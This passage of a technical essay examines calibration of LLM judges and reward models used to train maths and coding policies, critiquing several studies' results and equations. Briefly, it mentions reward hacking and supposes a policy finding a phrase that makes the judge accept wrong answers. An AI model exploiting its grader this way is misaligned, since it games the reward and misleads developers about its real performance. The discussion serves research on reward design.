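The constant $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $b$ shifts them up or down. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the developer chooses the $a$ and $b$ that minimize

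$$-\sum \bigl[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\bigr]$$

over the labelled answers. The developer then measures calibration on new answers, because a correction tends to look better on the answers used to fit it.

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted this map for two judges, using 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems. Their company's judge adds a trained output layer to the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The other judge is plain Qwen3.8-27B, with the score read from its token probabilities. The table shows what their fitted constants give for four raw scores.

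| Raw score | Company's judge ($a$ = 1.04, $b$ = −0.56) | Plain judge ($a$ = 0.72, $b$ = −0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

When $a$ is positive, the map is strictly increasing, so it keeps the order of the answers. A wrong answer that the judge scored above a right one still scores higher, and tied answers stay tied. In a group of two, GRPO's advantages don't change.

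In larger groups, the correction can change the sign of an advantage, just as miscalibration can. The company's map turns raw scores of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.10 into 0.85, 0.41 and 0.06, which moves the middle answer from 0.03 above the group's average to 0.03 below it.

Calibration also matters when a developer uses the size of the score. It affects which answers pass a threshold, how much the score counts relative to the check in a weighted sum, and how strongly a KL penalty constrains the policy. If the algorithm doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, calibration also affects how much each prompt contributes to the update.

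Correcting an overconfident judge can weaken the training signal, however. Suppose half of the answers are right, and a judge says 0.95 or 0.05 and is correct 70% of the time either way. Right answers then average 0.68 and wrong ones 0.32, a gap of 0.36. Calibration changes the scores to 0.7 and 0.3, and the gap shrinks to 0.16. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers are right, a calibrated score leaves a gap of

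$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{p(1-p)}$$

This is because the covariance between the score and correctness equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap, and for a calibrated score it also equals $\text{Var}(r)$. The gap reaches 1, as it does with a perfect check, only if the judge is always certain and always right. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make the two versions of this judge equivalent, since each gives only two scores.

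### A table for each kind of step

A lookup table replaces each score with the fraction of labelled answers with that score that were correct. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) applies a version of this to parts of a solution. It splits each solution into subgoals and matches each one to a typical skill, such as drawing a conclusion from known bounds. GPT-5-mini then scores the subgoal from 0 to 3 using a checklist for that skill.

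For each type of subgoal, the calibration method estimates how often solutions with a given mark go on to solve the whole task. It raises a mark of 2 if solutions marked 2 succeed about as often as those marked 3, and lowers any mark that overstates the chance of success.

Unlike a single Platt map applied to whole answers, such a table can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose one solution has two subgoals marked 3 and 1, and another has two subgoals both marked 2, so each solution averages 2. If the table turns marks of 1, 2 and 3 into 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the first solution averages 0.55 and the second 0.80. The table can also assign different values to the same mark for different types of subgoal.

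Calibrating marks separately for each skill requires more labels. Jiang and Ferraro ended up with 424 skill clusters for maths, so a table with four marks per cluster would have about 1,700 entries. An entry based on 100 solutions can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. On verifiable tasks the check supplies the labels, but each label describes the whole solution rather than its individual subgoals. A subgoal that appears mostly in easy problems will therefore get a high value even if it contributes little.

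Jiang and Ferraro trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a weight of 0.3 on these marks and 0.7 on the final answer. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 43.3% to 63.3%, compared with 51.7% when the same judge scored individual steps without the skills. We can't tell how much the table contributed, because the comparison also changed the units and the checklists. When the weight on the marks was 0.1 or 0.5, accuracy was the same 51.7% as with plain step scores, and at 0.7 it fell to 33.4%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so part of the peak at 0.3 may be luck.

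### Two judges on the same backbone

Agnihotri and Kapoor came closest to testing whether better calibration helps. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with corrected scores from one of two judges, with an answer key (a rule that compares the model's answer with the reference), or with random rewards. Neither judge saw the reference answers. The training used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the scores could affect training.

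| Reward | MATH500, 50 updates | MATH500, 100 updates | AIME 2024, 100 updates | AIME 2025, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.2% | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Plain judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Company's judge | 73.9% | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

On MATH500, rewards from the company's judge did as well as rewards from the answer key, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.8 to +1.5 points. They beat random rewards by 4.0 points, so the gain came from the judge's information. This is good evidence that a judge without reference answers can train a small model on problems of mixed difficulty. But the judge is about 15 times as large as the policy and may be able to solve most of the problems itself.

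The evidence that calibrating the judge produces a better model is weaker. On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run, the company's judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074, about half the plain judge's 0.141. But the resulting policies differed by only 1.3 points on MATH500, with an interval of −0.5 to +3.1, and the plain judge's policy was ahead halfway through training. Evaluating one checkpoint twice gave scores almost a point apart, so the final difference could easily be noise.

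Even a real difference wouldn't show that calibration was the cause, because the company's judge also ranked answers better. Its on-policy AUROC was 0.956, against 0.943 for the plain judge. When a group contained one right answer, the company's judge gave it the top score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the plain judge. Both judges had also received the Platt correction, though one stayed closer to the truth. A direct test would train one policy on a judge's raw scores and another on its corrected scores. I expect this would make little difference for the company's judge, since the correction changes its scores only modestly.

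The company that built the judge also ran the study, which tested one small policy only on maths, with one run per reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no reward hacking, but 100 updates may be too few for a policy to find a rare exploit.

### Hard problems and code

The company's judge was overconfident on hard problems, giving an average score of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right. It did worse than the answer key when the company trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed. The company trained three policies for 50 updates each. The first used the answer key, and the second used the judge's probability $r$ plus credit for progress, $r + 0.5(1-r)\,\text{prog}$. The third used the answer key but gave failed attempts half of their progress score.

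| Reward | MATH500 | Hardest MATH500 level | Accuracy on training problems, last 10 updates | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.2% | 44.8% | – | – |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% | 23.0% | 4 min |
| Judge alone | 74.1% | 48.9% | 19.6% | 13.5 min |
| Answer key with step credit | 75.7% | 52.1% | 21.6% | 8 min |

Adding step credit to the answer key raised MATH500 accuracy by 0.4 points, with an interval of −1.3 to +2.1. The step-credit policy was the only one with a significant gain over the untrained model on the two AIME sets combined (2.7 points), but its 1.0-point lead over the answer-key policy was not significant. Each update with step credit took twice as long, so training with the answer key alone could have run for about 100 updates in the same time. Step credit did not speed up early learning, since its policy scored 71.9% after 25 updates, compared with 75.0%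 for the answer-key policy.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation probably limited the effect of step credit. The progress scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 and were halved, so typical advantages are about 0.1 in a group where every answer fails. By comparison, a single right answer grouped with seven failures that average 0.25 credit gets an advantage of 0.66.

Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence for the weaker result with the judge alone. Right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key. But if wrong answers had an average progress score of about 0.5, nearly half of that 0.41 came from the credit for progress, which recalibrating $r$ would not remove. The judge also ranked answers less accurately than on the full set (an AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.956), and an increasing map cannot correct the ranking.

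Calibration has the same limit on code. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled programs lowered the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. But only 74% of the 487 programs with a raw score above 0.9 were correct, and giving them all a reward of about 0.74 wouldn't separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy on code.

### A reward model for software agents

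*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a reward model needs good calibration to train a policy reliably. Its reward models grade software agents, which fix reported problems in a codebase over many steps. Each reward model reads the record of the agent's work and the final code change, without running anything, and answers yes or no to whether the change solves the problem. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The training labels came from test results.

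Two early versions of the judge seemed equally good at picking the best of several attempts, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, however, one produced steady improvement and the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The successful version had about a third of the other's calibration error, but its AUROC was also higher by 0.095, so either property could explain the difference in training.

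Their main comparison has the same problem. They trained an agent with tests alone, with the final reward model alone, with both combined, and with a poorly calibrated reward model. The table gives the share of tasks each version solved on four benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
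| Reward model alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests and reward model | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The poorly calibrated model did far worse, but it was trained on only 5,000 examples, whereas the final model was trained on about 100,000 from more varied sources. Shum and colleagues report that its AUROC was also lower. The result shows that a bad reward model is harmful, but not that poor calibration made it bad.

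The combined reward is a weighted sum with $\lambda = 1$. A solved task earns 1 plus the score, a failed one earns the score alone, and an unfinished one loses a further 0.5, so a failure can never earn more than a success. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on this reward solved 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. That is only 15 more tasks, but the combined reward also did better on the other four benchmarks. These results are better evidence for adding a good graded score to tests than for calibrating that score.

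Their experiments suggest a cleaner test. They varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the reward model's training data and evaluated each resulting reward model on attempts by two agents.

| Successes to failures | Weaker agent: calibration error | Weaker agent: AUROC | Stronger agent: calibration error | Stronger agent: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.805 | 0.121 | 0.755 |
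| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.782 | 0.157 | 0.734 |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.778 | 0.541 | 0.738 |

Calibration error rose more than fourfold from the first ratio to the last, while AUROC hardly changed. A model trained mostly on failures presumably learns to predict failure, and Platt scaling could correct much of that bias without retraining the model. Training one agent on the uncorrected scores and another on the corrected scores would isolate the effect of calibration, but Shum and colleagues did not run this comparison.

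They also offer a theoretical argument. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct attempt $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, they claim that a calibrated score $r$ gives the same expected update as correctness itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\bigr]$$

This is false in general. A judge that gives every attempt the base rate is calibrated, but the left side is zero because the expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, and the right side usually is not. Calibration ensures that the errors average out among attempts with the same score, but the update multiplies each error by that attempt's own gradient, so the errors may not cancel. The equation would hold if the score captured everything about an attempt that predicts whether it is correct, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

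### When two judges disagree

A developer can use several judges instead of correcting one, and distrust the scores they disagree on. Suppose two judges each misgrade 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of answers, and when they agree, they are wrong only 6% of the time. If they mostly make the same mistakes, and both misgrade the same 15% of answers, they disagree on just 10%, and when they agree, they are wrong 17% of the time. Dropping the disagreements then removes few of the errors.

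In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues tested this on medical and science questions, using judges that graded answers against rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with single judges and with pairs. When a pair's ratings of an answer differed by more than a set share of the scale, the researchers replaced that answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, which made its advantage zero. HealthBench, the medical test, is graded by a model. GPQA-Diamond, the science test, is multiple choice, so its scores reflect correctness.

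| Judges used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 30.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% | 37.2% |
| The same pair, disagreements dropped | 36.4% | 41.2% |

Combining judges without dropping their disagreements did not produce a better model than using the best single judge. Dropping the disagreements did produce a better model on HealthBench, and the lead held when a model from another family regraded the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained with the best single judge in the study scored 40.6%. The model trained with the pair of judges scored 0.6 points higher, but the difference was not significant over five training runs.

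The HealthBench results also vary too much to attribute easily to the method. In a test with Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 prompts, the policy scored 31.4% with no answers dropped, 27.3% with 2% dropped, 33.0% with 5% and 25.1% with 14%. Dropping 2% of answers is unlikely to lower the score by four points by itself. Part of the variation probably comes from differences between training runs, which the reported confidence intervals leave out because they reflect only the choice of prompts.

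The judges disagreed mostly because one was stricter than the other. In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the rule dropped 25% of answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. If the disagreements had come from random errors, each judge would have given the higher rating about half the time. One dropped answer correctly chose motilin on a physiology question but left out a term that the rubric required. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 2.63. On a verifiable task, the rule would have discarded a correct answer.

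Liu and colleagues did not check the dropped answers against reference answers, so we can't tell from their data whether judges were wrong more often on the dropped answers than on the rest. If one judge were uniformly stricter than another, the difference would cancel out within a group anyway. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing the ratings would leave only disagreements about which answers are better.

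### Recalibrating as the policy changes

Because a judge's calibration depends on how often the policy is right, a correction fitted before training can go out of date. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are right, the log-odds that an answer with score $s$ is right are

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

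If the policy becomes more or less accurate but the judge scores right and wrong answers as before, only the second term changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their correction on a set of answers, 36% of which were right. A corrected score of 0.50 should become 0.27 if this share falls to 17%, as on the hard problems, and 0.81 if it rises to 70%.

This fits the direction of the errors they found. On the full training set, both judges scored answers too low on average. The untrained policy already got at least half of its attempts right on more than two thirds of those problems. On the hard problems, the company's judge scored answers too high. A developer could correct for such shifts by using the accuracy that the check records during training to adjust only $b$.

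Changes in the kinds of answer the policy gives are harder to correct, because they alter the first term as well. If the policy discovers a phrase that makes the judge accept wrong answers, a high score becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Refitting the calibration would lower the score of every answer the judge rates highly, including the correct ones, and leave the exploit ranked just as high.

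Training a reward model on answers from the policy it will grade doesn't guarantee good calibration either. For the weaker of their two agents, Shum and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.148 when the reward model was trained on the agent's own attempts, 0.113 when it was trained on another model's, and 0.033 when it was trained on a mixture. For the stronger agent, training on its own attempts gave the lowest error, 0.067. Calibration therefore has to be measured on the policy's current answers, whatever data the judge was trained on.

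Grading old answers again doesn't show whether a judge is still calibrated. Jiang and Ferraro had their judge re-mark 20 fixed subgoals for each type of task at five points in training, and nearly all the marks stayed the same. The judge was therefore consistent, but a mark of 2 may no longer have predicted the same chance of success, because the policy was writing different solutions as training went on.

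Moonshot AI's method for Kimi K2 keeps training the judge on the policy's latest answers to checkable prompts. Unlike a refit, this can also change how the judge ranks answers. But good calibration on checkable prompts may not carry over to prompts without a check, because the share of right answers may be different there.

Remeasuring calibration takes few labels. If 17% of hard answers are right, an estimate of that share from 100 labeled answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that an average score of 0.28 is too high. On verifiable tasks, the check can supply these labels at every update.

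Those labels don't help rank answers that the check rejects. If the target is passing the check, every failed answer has a calibrated score of 0, so a group of failures again provides no signal. The developer needs a different target, such as how often the policy reaches a right answer when it continues from a given step. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured this for 800 failed solutions to test their judge but did not use it to calibrate the progress score.
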